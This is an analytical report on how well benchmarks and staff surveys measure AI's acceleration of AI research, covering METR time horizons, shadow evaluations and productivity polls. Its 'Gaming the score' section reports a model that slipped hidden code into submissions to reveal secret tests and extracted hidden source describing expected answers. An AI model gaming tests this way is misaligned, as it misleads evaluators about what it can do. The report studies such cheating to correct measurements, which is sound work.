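The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because METR needs plenty of tasks the model fails to find where the curve crosses 50%, and it had few left. Cotra's post counts 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated at more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The estimate therefore rests on a handful of failures, and one faulty task can change it substantially. Only five of the 228 tasks are at the 16-hour level. When METR added the Mythos Preview figure in May 2026, it also warned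 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already said that even the enlarged set was nearly saturated.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next round of results, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on November 20. It includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set, and tasks that are more open-ended. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra's median forecast of that length for the end of 2026 was 24 hours.

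The measured speed of the trend also depends on the choice of tasks. For the same models released since 2023, the old task set gave a doubling time of 165 days and the enlarged set gave 131. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty because it had no strict rule for choosing them.

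Equal proportional increases in time horizon may not require equal improvements in a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with a small improvement, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a tenfold rise, took a much larger one. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, the relationship was close to METR's straight line. Part of the early growth in time horizons was therefore easier to achieve than the chart suggests, but this is no reason to discount the later growth from half an hour to many hours.

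### Anthropic's training-speed test

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it tests how fast Claude can make code that trains a small AI model, while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. Anthropic says a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

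Anthropic warns that these multiples depend heavily on how much room the starting code leaves for improvement, and that they don't mean real training runs have become 52 times faster. Specialists have already spent months working on the code for a frontier training run, so nobody is going to find a 52x speed-up in it.

The comparison between models is sounder because they all had the same starting code, and the comparison with a person is also sounder, up to a point. A 52-fold speedup, against a person's fourfold one, does not make Claude thirteen times as good at the task. On a logarithmic scale like RE-Bench's, a person doubles the speed twice in a working day, and Mythos Preview doubled it 5.7 times. Anthropic gives no figure for a person with a week, and RE-Bench showed how much a longer time limit can help people.

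The test's score has no fixed maximum, so it distinguishes between strong models for longer than a set of pass-or-fail tasks does, although the chips eventually limit how high the score can go.

### Leaked answers

A model may have seen the answer to a task during training. SWE-bench is highly vulnerable to this because its bug reports and their human-written fixes are on the public internet. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the checked subset of SWE-bench in February 2026, after finding that leading models, including its own, could reproduce some of the official fixes from memory. It had also audited tasks that models often failed and found that more than half had tests that rejected correct solutions.

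METR keeps many of its tasks private and runs outside models only where the provider agrees not to store the data. This makes leaks less likely, but private tasks are harder for outsiders to inspect. A company can still train for a benchmark without having the answers. *How to game the METR plot*, a blog post, points out that METR had published a short description of each task in the collection that supplies most of its longer tasks. The post's author thinks METR had only six tasks between two and four hours long when it tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, most of them cybersecurity contests. Training on similar contests would therefore have lengthened a model's horizon without making it better at other work.

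### The software around the model

A model needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, feeds back the results and keeps it running, so a benchmark score measures the model and scaffold together. In December 2025, the makers of CORE-Bench reported that the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 42% with their own scaffold and 78% with Claude Code. They then checked the grading by hand, found that correct answers had been rejected, and raised the 78% to 95%, leaving little of the benchmark unsolved.

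A company's own scaffold isn't always the better one. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it tried OpenAI's Codex software as well as its usual scaffold, and the horizon came out much lower. METR suspects that Codex suits a different way of working from the one its tasks require. The same evaluation shows how several of these choices can move the result for a single model:

| How METR treated the test | Horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
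|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2 hours 42 minutes |
| Without seven tasks that looked faulty | 3 hours 28 minutes |
| Counting attempts that cheated as successes | 3 hours 50 minutes |
| With the Codex scaffold, on slightly different tasks | under 1 hour |

All of these except the last fall well inside METR's interval for the main estimate, which ran from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Removing the faulty tasks lengthened GPT-5's horizon by the same 28%. An error that affects every model equally shifts the whole trend line without changing its slope, so comparisons between models are more reliable than any single figure.

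### Gaming the score

An agent trying to raise its score may find a way to do so without doing the task. METR uses AI models and keyword searches to look for this in the attempts, has several people review the suspected cases, and counts clear ones as failures.

Correcting for cheating changed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's score only modestly in 2025, but by June 2026 it could substantially change a model's score. METR found a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run on the same scaffold. In one task, the model's trial submissions contained hidden code that revealed part of the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR concluded that its estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how such attempts were detected and treated.

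Counting a run in which the model cheated as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, but counting it as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the work honestly, which nobody knows. The correction also misses any cheating that reviewers don't spot. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a high rate may not be due to the model alone.

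### Noisy human timings

The human completion times used to calculate the time horizon are less reliable than they look. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, a summary of METR's original paper, explains that METR paid people extra for speed or success and stopped them after eight hours. This limit makes it hard to time the longest tasks. The enlarged set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, which matter most for current models, but METR had measured times for only five of them and used estimates for the rest.

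Using only successful attempts also makes tasks look shorter than they are. If one person finishes in six hours and two others are still stuck after eight, the task is recorded as taking six hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts lengthened the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. But METR thinks its times are probably too long for someone who already knows the project, because the people it hires start each task without that knowledge, much like new employees.

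The same reanalysis tested how the results would change if METR's timings were consistently off by as much as people typically differ from one another. The horizons changed by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 16-hour horizon might really be 7 hours or 37. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every task takes twice as long as METR's timings indicate, every model's horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same.

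Outsiders could check this because METR publishes its analysis code and much of its data. ErnestScribbler identified a possible bias that can't be tested with the public data. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, those tasks would look too short compared with the easy ones, and the error would grow as models improved. This could change the estimated doubling time, so ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test it.

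## What benchmark results say about real research

A high score on these benchmarks, even a valid one, means that AI is making research faster only if four other things are true. The benchmark's tasks must resemble the ones researchers really have. Researchers must find the output good enough to use. Instructing the AI and checking its work must take less time than it saves. And the tasks must matter enough to the whole project that finishing them sooner brings a better model sooner.

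Suppose a programmer takes 60 minutes to fix a bug without AI and 15 minutes to check an AI's fix. If she can use 60% of the AI's fixes and has to start again on the rest, the average bug takes her 15 + 0.4 × 60 = 39 minutes, a speed uplift of 1.5x. If she can use only 36% of them, the average is 53 minutes and the uplift is 1.1x. But if she can repair an unusable fix in 20 minutes instead of starting again, the average falls to 28 minutes and the uplift is 2.2x, even at 36%. A benchmark score at best estimates one of these numbers, the share of fixes she can use.

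### Fixes that pass the tests

The drop from 60% to 36% is about as large as the gap METR (2026) found between passing a benchmark's tests and satisfying a project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. The study covers ordinary software work, though one of its three projects is scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library. METR paid four maintainers to review 296 fixes by five AI models, without telling them who had written each fix. The fixes addressed 95 problems from the checked subset of SWE-bench, which is built from real bug reports. In the main analysis, the maintainers reviewed only fixes that had passed the tests, and METR counted the others as rejected.

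Maintainers don't always agree with each other, so METR also had them review 47 fixes that people had written and the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided the acceptance rate for AI fixes by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its fixes accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50%. The adjusted rate was on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark score, compared with 35 points before the adjustment. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the tests.

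The gap greatly changes the estimated time horizon. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes on these tasks when judged by the benchmark's tests, but about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers' decisions. METR warns that both figures are unstable because the tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, but it considers it a robust finding that the tests greatly overstate the time horizon. It is much less sure that the models were improving more slowly by the maintainers' standard. That difference was no longer statistically significant when METR looked only at models that led the field when they were released.

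Maintainers rejected some fixes because they did not solve the problem or broke other code, and others only because the code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Bad style is usually quicker to repair than a wrong solution, so a rejected fix can still save time. But even when METR counted every fix that the maintainers rated more than 80% of the way to acceptable, the models' scores were roughly half their test scores.

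The agents had one attempt at each problem, while a human contributor normally gets comments and revises. METR thinks better prompting could remove many of the faults and does not claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The study is becoming dated, since its newest model came out in September 2025. Many Anthropic staff thought Claude's code was worse than their own in late 2025 but about as good by mid-2026. Their employer sells the model, so blind review by maintainers would be a better test of the code's quality.

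Automated tests can also be too strict, as OpenAI found when it audited part of SWE-bench. Programmers wrote the tests to check one particular code change, so the tests may reject a correct fix that solves the problem in another way. When maintainers reviewed failed fixes for 27 problems, METR found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one problem, though it had not picked those fixes at random.

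### Two unpublished papers

The human fixes in METR's study changed about 17 lines of code on average, far less work than a research project. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested something much closer to a full project in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They found two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet made public. They gave an agent the central question of each paper, and the paper's own authors then graded the agent's answer as if reviewing it for the conference. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. The agents could not have found the answers online or learned them in training, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

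One question was whether researchers can split a chatbot's personality into separate traits and control each one by changing the model's weights. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate on new data, without raising false alarms over harmless changes.

Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, using an open-source scaffold called OpenClaw. It had $3,000 to spend on model use, rented chips for experiments and full access to the web. It could also send drafts to several AI reviewers. The human graders rejected both papers:

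| Criterion | Personality paper | Alarm paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The researchers stepped in only to patch a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable rewrite. Before seeing the results, nine of eleven colleagues predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors. The graders also liked the agents' opening hypotheses, which resembled their own early ideas.

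The agents then dropped those hypotheses too quickly. The one working on personality had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. The one working on the alarm tried six approaches in 14 hours, mostly on data with artificial changes, and gave up on all of them. With more than 100 hours left, it decided to write a paper arguing that no alarm of that kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

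The agents did not correct course when criticized. Their AI reviewers spotted many of the faults that the human graders later raised, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have been enough to disqualify them. However, Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had misrepresented results to make a paper look better, and the agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

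The team repeated the alarm experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's Codex scaffold. This agent found a real dataset to test on, which was an improvement. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing the paper. It too reported a negative result from experiments that were too small.

### How far the shadow evaluations generalise

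The sample was only two questions, and the graders were not neutral. They knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. The core team also discloses that it is known for thinking runaway self-improvement by AI is unlikely. It published the graders' reviews so that others can check its conclusions, but withheld the detailed logs for one question because the original paper is not yet public. Bias probably doesn't fully explain the low grades, since the AI reviewers raised many of the same objections.

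The lack of a human comparison is a harder problem, because nobody gave human researchers the same question and six days. The original research took months and used far more computing power. The grades show that the agents fell short of a top conference paper, but not how they compare with a good PhD student working for a week. The agents also had to submit a paper and couldn't report failure instead, which may have pushed them towards writing up negative results.

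The scaffold may have caused some of the failures. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* news report, includes an outside expert's view that a stricter scaffold would solve some of the problems. A reader commenting on AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by two of the researchers, similarly suggested that the software around the model could keep track of time and decide when work is good enough. The Codex result is some evidence against this explanation, though the team had spent less time refining that setup. After some trial runs, the team had also asked a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, to improve the OpenClaw scaffold, but the changes did not seem to fix the main problems.

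Newer models have done poorly on a similar test. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes early results from InnovationEval, in which agents try to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they have never seen. That technique lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. With thousands of dollars' worth of chip time, the best attempt achieved 15% of the technique's gains. The test is scored automatically, so the agents' failure can't be due to biased graders, but it covers only one invention.

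These results don't show a lasting limit on originality. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, as *Understanding AI* reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. A computer can check the proof step by step, so Alpöge and Claude could tell whether an argument worked. The agents in the shadow evaluations had no such check, and they did worst at judging for themselves whether an experiment was large enough to rule out an idea.

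### When execution was the obstacle

The main obstacle seems to have been different a year earlier. Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) built *ResearchGym* from five prize-winning or highlighted conference papers from 2025. They removed each paper's new method from its code but left the data, the scoring scripts and the older methods that the paper had improved on. An agent had to invent a method that beat the older ones. The five tasks contain 39 sub-tasks, most of which test the method on another dataset or in another setting.

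An agent running on GPT-5 attempted each task three times. It beat the best older method in only one of the 15 runs and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. The successful run was on explaining a model's predictions from time series, where the main test used two versions of the same measure. On one, the agent scored 0.589, above the 0.463 reached by the original paper, which ICML (another leading conference) had picked as a "spotlight". On the other, it scored 0.525, below both the paper (0.602) and the older method (0.573).

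ResearchGym's summary scores can overstate an agent's progress. Garikaparthi and colleagues divide the agent's score by the paper's without subtracting the older method's score. In one task, the agent's best accuracy was 80.4%, or 91% of the paper's 88.0%, but the older method, which the agent had from the start, reached 86.8%. On RE-Bench's scale, which subtracts the starting score, the agent would have scored about −5.

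GPT-5 mainly struggled to get its ideas to work. To test whether the agent lacked ideas or failed to carry them out, the researchers also described the paper's winning idea to it in a few sentences, without code, and it still did not beat the older methods. In one of these runs, it wrote a sensible plan for a system to generate artificial training data, but the system never produced any. In a separate experiment, an agent that could run several jobs at once saw empty logs, assumed the jobs had failed and cancelled them after 52 minutes.

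Opus 4.8 had little trouble with that part of the job in the shadow evaluations, which suggests that execution improved a great deal within a year while judgment improved less. This comparison is only tentative because the ResearchGym runs started with 12 hours and $10 of model use, while the shadow evaluations allowed six days and $3,000. However, another 12 hours and $10 did not help the GPT-5 agent. Both sets of agents also committed to an approach too early. More than 20 ResearchGym runs on one task all produced variations of the same method under different names.

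### Sending AI-written papers to peer review

Peer review seems a natural test of open-ended research, since conferences already use it to judge people's work. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, built a system called the AI Scientist that writes machine-learning papers from idea to finished text. According to Huxiu, the company published results from an improved version in *Nature* in March 2026. Reviewers for a workshop at a 2025 conference scored three of the system's papers without knowing which were AI-written, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Sakana had agreed in advance to withdraw it. Another company, Intology, had a paper accepted at a main conference, though people helped with the manuscript, the internal review and the replies to reviewers.

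One acceptance is weak evidence because reviews are so noisy. NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. Reviewers also have only a few hours for each paper and are not expected to check every technical detail.

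Generating papers is cheap, so a company can submit many and announce only the successes. If each paper had a one-in-ten chance of acceptance, a company that submitted ten would have a 65% chance of at least one success. Sakana's result is more informative than most because the company disclosed all three of its submissions. The result shows that an AI system could sometimes write a paper that satisfied workshop reviewers, but not that the paper's finding was correct or useful to other researchers.

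### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has tried to measure judgment one decision at a time. In real Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026, it found 129 moments when one of its researchers took a wrong turn while investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step.

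Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time. Anthropic considers this an early sign that models are getting better at the judgment calls research depends on. With 129 moments, each percentage has a margin of error of about eight or nine points. The 13-point rise is therefore probably a real improvement, but its size is uncertain.

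The 64% does not mean that the model has better judgment than the researchers, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when they had gone wrong. It ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, and there the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Suppose that a model wins 64% of the time when the researcher is about to go wrong and 20% of the time otherwise. Researchers would then have to be going wrong at about two-thirds of their decisions before the model became the better choice overall. (The 20% figure covers several models, so Mythos Preview alone may do better.)

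The judging is also uneven. The judge had the outcome of the researcher's step but had to predict the outcome of the model's suggestion, which nobody had tried. Hindsight makes a wrong turn look worse and a strong move look better, so it helps the model on the 129 moments where the researcher took a wrong turn and hurts it on the 127 where the researcher made a strong move. Having one copy of Claude judge another could also add bias.

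Even so, a model that often suggests a better idea when a researcher is about to waste several hours could be useful as a second opinion. The researcher would have to recognise which suggestions to take, and Anthropic didn't test whether researchers could do this.

### Why scores can mislead in either direction

Scores can overstate how useful AI is because benchmark tasks are tidier than real ones. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, add that many benchmarks measure progress over older models instead of comparing AI with people. Epoch AI therefore had six models attempt 11 tasks from its own work, which is research about AI rather than model building. The tasks included designing graphics and planning research projects, and Epoch graded the results by the standards it applies to its staff. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements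 on average. How much time that saves depends on which requirements they missed. A missing chart label takes a minute to add, but a wrong number in a table may force someone to redo the whole analysis.

Scores can also understate how useful AI is, because most tests have the agent work without human help. David Africa, who graded the personality paper, noted in a progress report that the agent's hypotheses were growing "narrower and less interesting" as it discarded earlier ones. In ordinary use, he could have told it to go back and test those properly. Benchmarks rarely measure what an agent achieves with a few minutes of expert advice a day, which is closer to how researchers use agents.

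Researchers can also run an agent many times and keep the best result. Even a success rate of one in 15 can be useful when runs are inexpensive, and the initial ResearchGym runs cost at most $10 each in model use. A lab with a reliable automatic score could do hundreds of runs and select the best result with little staff time. Without such a score, staff would have to read all the failures to find the success. Anthropic says that reviewing code has already become a bottleneck as its staff produce more of it with AI.

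How much this matters depends on how much AI progress comes from work that can be scored automatically. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from incremental work, in which researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and that Claude is now very good at this. AI as Normal Technology expects rapid gains in areas such as efficiency, where success is easy to measure, but doubts that they will add up to broad self-improvement. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much frontier development relies on open-ended research. If the answer is very little, agents could fail every shadow evaluation and still speed up AI development, as far as available computing power allows.

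If the tasks and the scaffold stay the same and cheating is under control, a rising score shows that newer models are better at that kind of task. It can also show that a whole type of work is coming within reach, as happened with the engineering that GPT-5 failed at in ResearchGym. But doubling a score or a time horizon does not mean that research goes twice as fast. Benchmark results carry over most directly to real work that also has an automatic score, such as making a lab's training code run faster.

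## Surveys of researchers and engineers

Much of a researcher's work can't be scored automatically, so the simplest way to find out how much AI helps with it is to ask the researcher. A survey costs little and can cover every part of the job, including judgment and ideas. An AI company can also survey its staff about a model that nobody outside the company has used. But it is harder than it seems for researchers to estimate how much more productive AI makes them.

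### How people arrive at a number

In March 2026, Anthropic polled its research staff on Slack, and its *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* (2026) gives the wording. Anthropic asked how much more they had produced over the past week than they would have without any AI model. The eight options were 1x, 1.25x, 1.5x, 2x, 3x, 5x, 10x, and 20x or more. Anthropic used an example to explain that the multiple referred to core team projects that people would have worked on with or without AI, and added that a quick estimate was fine.

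To answer, a researcher has to recall her week, which may have been unusual. She may also remember the hour in which AI did something impressive better than the afternoon she lost to a bad suggestion. Memory is less reliable over longer periods. In an earlier study, Anthropic (2025) asked staff about their productivity twelve months before and acknowledged that memory distorts such answers.

A survey respondent estimating AI's effect on her work has to imagine doing the same work without AI. The programmers in METR's early-2025 trial had just finished their tasks, and they still overestimated AI's effect by about 40 percentage points. A researcher who hasn't written code by hand for months has even less basis for the comparison.

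She also has to decide which tasks to count. Anthropic's example limits the question to projects she would have worked on anyway, but within such a project she may have run ten experiments where she would once have run two. If she counts all ten as output, her answer includes eight she would never have run by hand. Anthropic notes that many employees now do different kinds of work than they did when models were weaker, which makes the comparison harder still.

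Finally, she has to combine the effects on all her tasks into one number. Suppose her week's work would have taken 40 hours without AI, and AI makes half of those hours' work ten times faster but doesn't help with the rest. The work now takes 2 + 20 = 22 hours, so the speed uplift is 1.8x. If she averages 10x and 1x instead, she gets 5.5x. Someone who answers in a few seconds could easily do something closer to averaging.

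The answer options can also affect the result. In the March poll, nobody could report that AI had slowed them down, because the lowest option was 1x. Someone unsure may also assume the middle of the scale is normal, which in this poll was 2x or 3x.

### Anthropic's 2025 staff study

Anthropic conducted the earlier study in August 2025, when Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were its best models. It surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers. On average, they said they used Claude in 59% of their work and got 50% more done because of it. They recalled figures of 28% and 20% for a year earlier. About one in seven said Claude had more than doubled their productivity.

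People reported these gains in Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, the questionnaire for the study. They could choose "I get less done than before", no significant change, or one of six levels of gain. The first five levels were bands of 20 percentage points, and the last covered everything above 100%. An average therefore depends on the number assigned to the last band. Because 14% of people chose that band, counting each of them as a 300% gain instead of 100% would raise the average by 28 points.

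The first question on the form was the respondent's name, and Anthropic acknowledges that employees who are not anonymous may flatter the company's product. Just over half of the answers came from posts in Slack channels. The rest came from direct messages to 207 people in 20 teams, of whom 31% replied. People who were especially keen on Claude, or had strong opinions about it, were probably more likely to take part.

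Staff estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not otherwise have been done, which may be the most informative result. This included documentation and testing, small tools, and exploratory work that would have taken too long by hand. Since Claude was involved in 59% of their work, about 16% of everything they did (0.27 × 0.59) was extra.

About half of the reported 50% gain may consist of tasks that nobody had thought worth doing by hand. Suppose a team produces 100 units of work without Claude and 150 with it. If 16% of the 150 is extra work, that is 24 units, which leaves 126 units of work that somebody would have done anyway. This estimate is rough because respondents answered in wide bands and "16% of the work" could refer to hours instead of output. The extra work can still be useful. For example, one researcher ran many copies of Claude at once to test different approaches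 to the same problem, which could well lead to a better result.

Anthropic also asked separately about time and output for each kind of task, such as debugging or writing tests. People typically reported slightly less time and considerably more output, but some reported spending much more time on tasks when they used Claude. Several had to clean up its code or work out what it did. Others kept going with problems they would once have given up on, so extra time doesn't always mean that Claude was unhelpful.

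Anthropic knew about METR's finding that programmers overestimate how much AI helps, but suggested that its own staff might do better because they chose their tasks well. It said the work they reported keeping for themselves resembled the conditions in which AI had slowed METR's programmers, such as large codebases full of unwritten knowledge. This is plausible, but the evidence that the staff chose well came from their own opinions.

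### The March 2026 poll

By early 2026 staff opinion had become important evidence at Anthropic. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The March poll, about an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, had 130 responses. People chose whether to take part, and Anthropic told them to skip the question if they had not made meaningful use of the model, which left out anyone who had tried it briefly and gone back to older tools.

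The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4x. In its June account, Anthropic calls this figure the median, but that would be unlikely. There was no option between 3x and 5x, so the median of the 130 answers could be 4x only if exactly half were 3x or less and half were 5x or more. Anthropic may have mislabelled the geometric mean.

Anthropic became more cautious about the number over time. When it first reported the result in April, Anthropic wrote that it took the figure seriously and that the figure matched its own experience of the model. Later that month, in the system card for Opus 4.7, it described the poll as informal and said it was highly uncertain about the number, though the question might be useful for tracking change over time. In June, Anthropic wrote that the true gain in March was probably "somewhat lower" than 4x, because many respondents might not have thought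 carefully about biases or the question's meaning, and because METR had shown that such estimates can be too high. Anthropic still found it plausible that many of its technical staff were doing their core work several times faster.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticises the first report, which did not include the question's wording. Under the essay's strict definition, a 4x gain means that Anthropic would be equally happy if its technical staff lost all AI assistance but did everything four times faster, including meetings, reading and thinking. By this standard, the essay guesses with low confidence that the gain is about 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone. If the quick Slack poll's 4x figure were taken at face value, the essay's median forecast for AI that automates coding would move from four years away to about 1.3.

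The 1.55x and the 4x could both be honest answers. The researcher in the earlier example, who can do half her tasks ten times faster with AI, might report a large multiple for her output. But she finishes all her tasks only 1.8 times faster, so her employer should prefer a version of her who did everything four times faster without AI.

Anthropic also asked 18 people about Mythos Preview without requiring them to give a multiple. It listed eleven abilities of an entry-level researcher or engineer and asked whether the model already had each one, or would probably have it after three months of work on its tools. About 13 people thought the model could already manage a day-long task alone, and about 12 thought it could manage a well-defined week-long task. Only about two thought it understood the organisation's priorities. One considered it a full replacement for an entry-level employee, and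 four more gave it at least even odds of becoming one within the three months.

A question about a particular ability is easier to answer because people can recall whether they have seen the model do it. Even so, Anthropic had asked for only ten minutes of people's time, and it suspected that the numbers for full replacement would fall if it discussed the question with them, as they had at the previous release. Those numbers are weak evidence, even if many people gave the same answer, because a short conversation might change them.

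Anthropic did not survey staff again for its next two models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, because both were less capable than Mythos Preview. The gap of several months makes the poll less useful for tracking change over time, which was supposed to be its main use. The March result also can't be compared with the 50% gain of August 2025, because Anthropic asked different people a different question with a different scale.

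### METR's survey of 349 technical workers

METR ran a more careful survey between February and April 2026. Its 349 respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. They had been programming for 12 years on average but had programmed with AI agents for only seven months. Half regularly used Claude Code. METR found respondents through GitHub (a site where programmers share code), university and conference directories, social media and its staff's contacts.

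Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part. People willing to complete a long questionnaire about AI have probably thought about the subject a lot and may have unusual views. METR paid around 70% of the respondents an average of $200 each, which should have attracted some people with little interest in AI. But the response rate was too low to tell how the typical programmer on the list would have answered.

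The main improvement over earlier surveys was that METR asked about value as well as speed, and asked about value in three ways:

| What METR asked | Answer that implies a value uplift of 2x |
|---|---|
| How many months would it have taken, without AI, to produce work as valuable as last month's? | 2 months |
| How many copies of you, working without AI, would your team need to replace you? | 2 copies, or more if they lose time coordinating |
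| What fraction of the value would you have produced without AI? | Half |

There was a meaningful gap between answers to the first and third questions. Accurate answers would have agreed, because someone who needs twice as long produces half as much in the same time. METR also did not clearly find higher answers to the question about copies, which it had expected because two people rarely get twice as much done as one. This suggests that many respondents did not think the scenario through.

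The medians for these three questions ranged from 1.4x to 2x, compared with 3x for speed. METR had expected a larger difference, because spending even a few hours a week on tasks that people do only because AI makes them quick would greatly inflate the speed figure. Perhaps few respondents spent even that much time on such tasks, or perhaps they found it hard to separate value from speed, in which case the value figures are also too high.

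The 3x figure is the best comparison for Anthropic's 4x, since both measure something closer to speed or quantity than to value. Anthropic's staff also had expert colleagues to learn from and a stronger model that the public could not use. Either those advantages or exaggeration could explain the remaining difference.

METR also asked one of the value questions about other years. The median answer rose about 50%, from 1.3x for March 2025 to 2x for March 2026, and the median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5x. Changing the form of the question can raise the 2026 answer by about 40%, from 1.4x to 2x. A company that rewords its survey between two releases could therefore create or hide most of a year's change.

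The estimate for March 2025 seems consistent with METR's observation that programmers in its trial at about that time believed AI was speeding them up by roughly 32%. However, the trial measured a slowdown, so this agreement is weaker support for the estimate than it appears. Both groups recalled a similar impression of the early 2025 tools, and that impression was wrong in the one group whose work was timed.

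### Checking answers against each other

METR gave each response points for signs of carelessness or contradiction, and removed responses with more than five points. A response got three points if the person claimed that AI made them clearly faster but their work clearly less valuable, or the reverse. It got fewer points if the answers to two value questions differed by a large factor, or if the person thought AI had helped them more in 2025 than in 2026.

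METR removed only 10 of the 359 original responses (3%), although only about a third had no flags. The most common problem was that people's estimates of how they divided their working time added up to at least 150%. If people make such errors about time they actually worked, their estimates for an imaginary month without AI are unlikely to be precise. The median speed uplift was also sensitive to how strictly METR filtered the responses, but most of the other main results were not.

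Respondents' answers to the three value questions were moderately correlated, which rules out pure guessing. The answers could still all reflect the same error, because someone who wrongly believes that AI has tripled their output will give high answers to all three questions. METR adds that people may have noticed the repetition and made their answers match.

As a different kind of check, METR asked people what they would give up to keep their AI tools for a month. The median answer was 29% of salary. A figure that high is broadly what one would expect if AI made people much more productive, but METR considers it weak evidence. An AI model had estimated the salaries from people's employers and locations, and some people offered more than their estimated pay. Employees are also the wrong people to ask, since most of the benefit of their extra work goes to their employer.

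METR's own staff reported lower value gains than any other group. METR suggests that its staff know about the gap between perceived and measured gains, so they may have corrected their estimates towards the truth, or overcorrected. It also suggests that they may do different work, or have less freedom to switch to tasks that suit AI. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. Selection could also contribute, because METR's staff and their contacts responded at a much higher rate than strangers did, and a group in which nearly everyone responds includes the people who have little to report.

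Among the other groups, people reported larger gains if they used AI more, had more experience with it or worked at startups. This could mean that practice makes the tools more useful, or equally that people who believe in the tools use them more.

METR also examined the claims of the seven respondents who had reported a gain of at least 10x on two or more of the value questions. It looked at public work that two of them had done with AI and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Two others described accomplishments that did not fit METR's sense of what agents could do. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought this increased speed or quantity more than value. METR didn't have enough information to judge the last two.

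METR confirmed none of the seven claims. It acknowledges that the review was informal and that the reviewers had their own expectations, and gains inside a private codebase could be real without leaving any public trace. Seven extreme answers out of 349 hardly affect the median. But the many people who answered 2x or 3x may also have exaggerated, and claims of that size are much harder to check from someone's public work.

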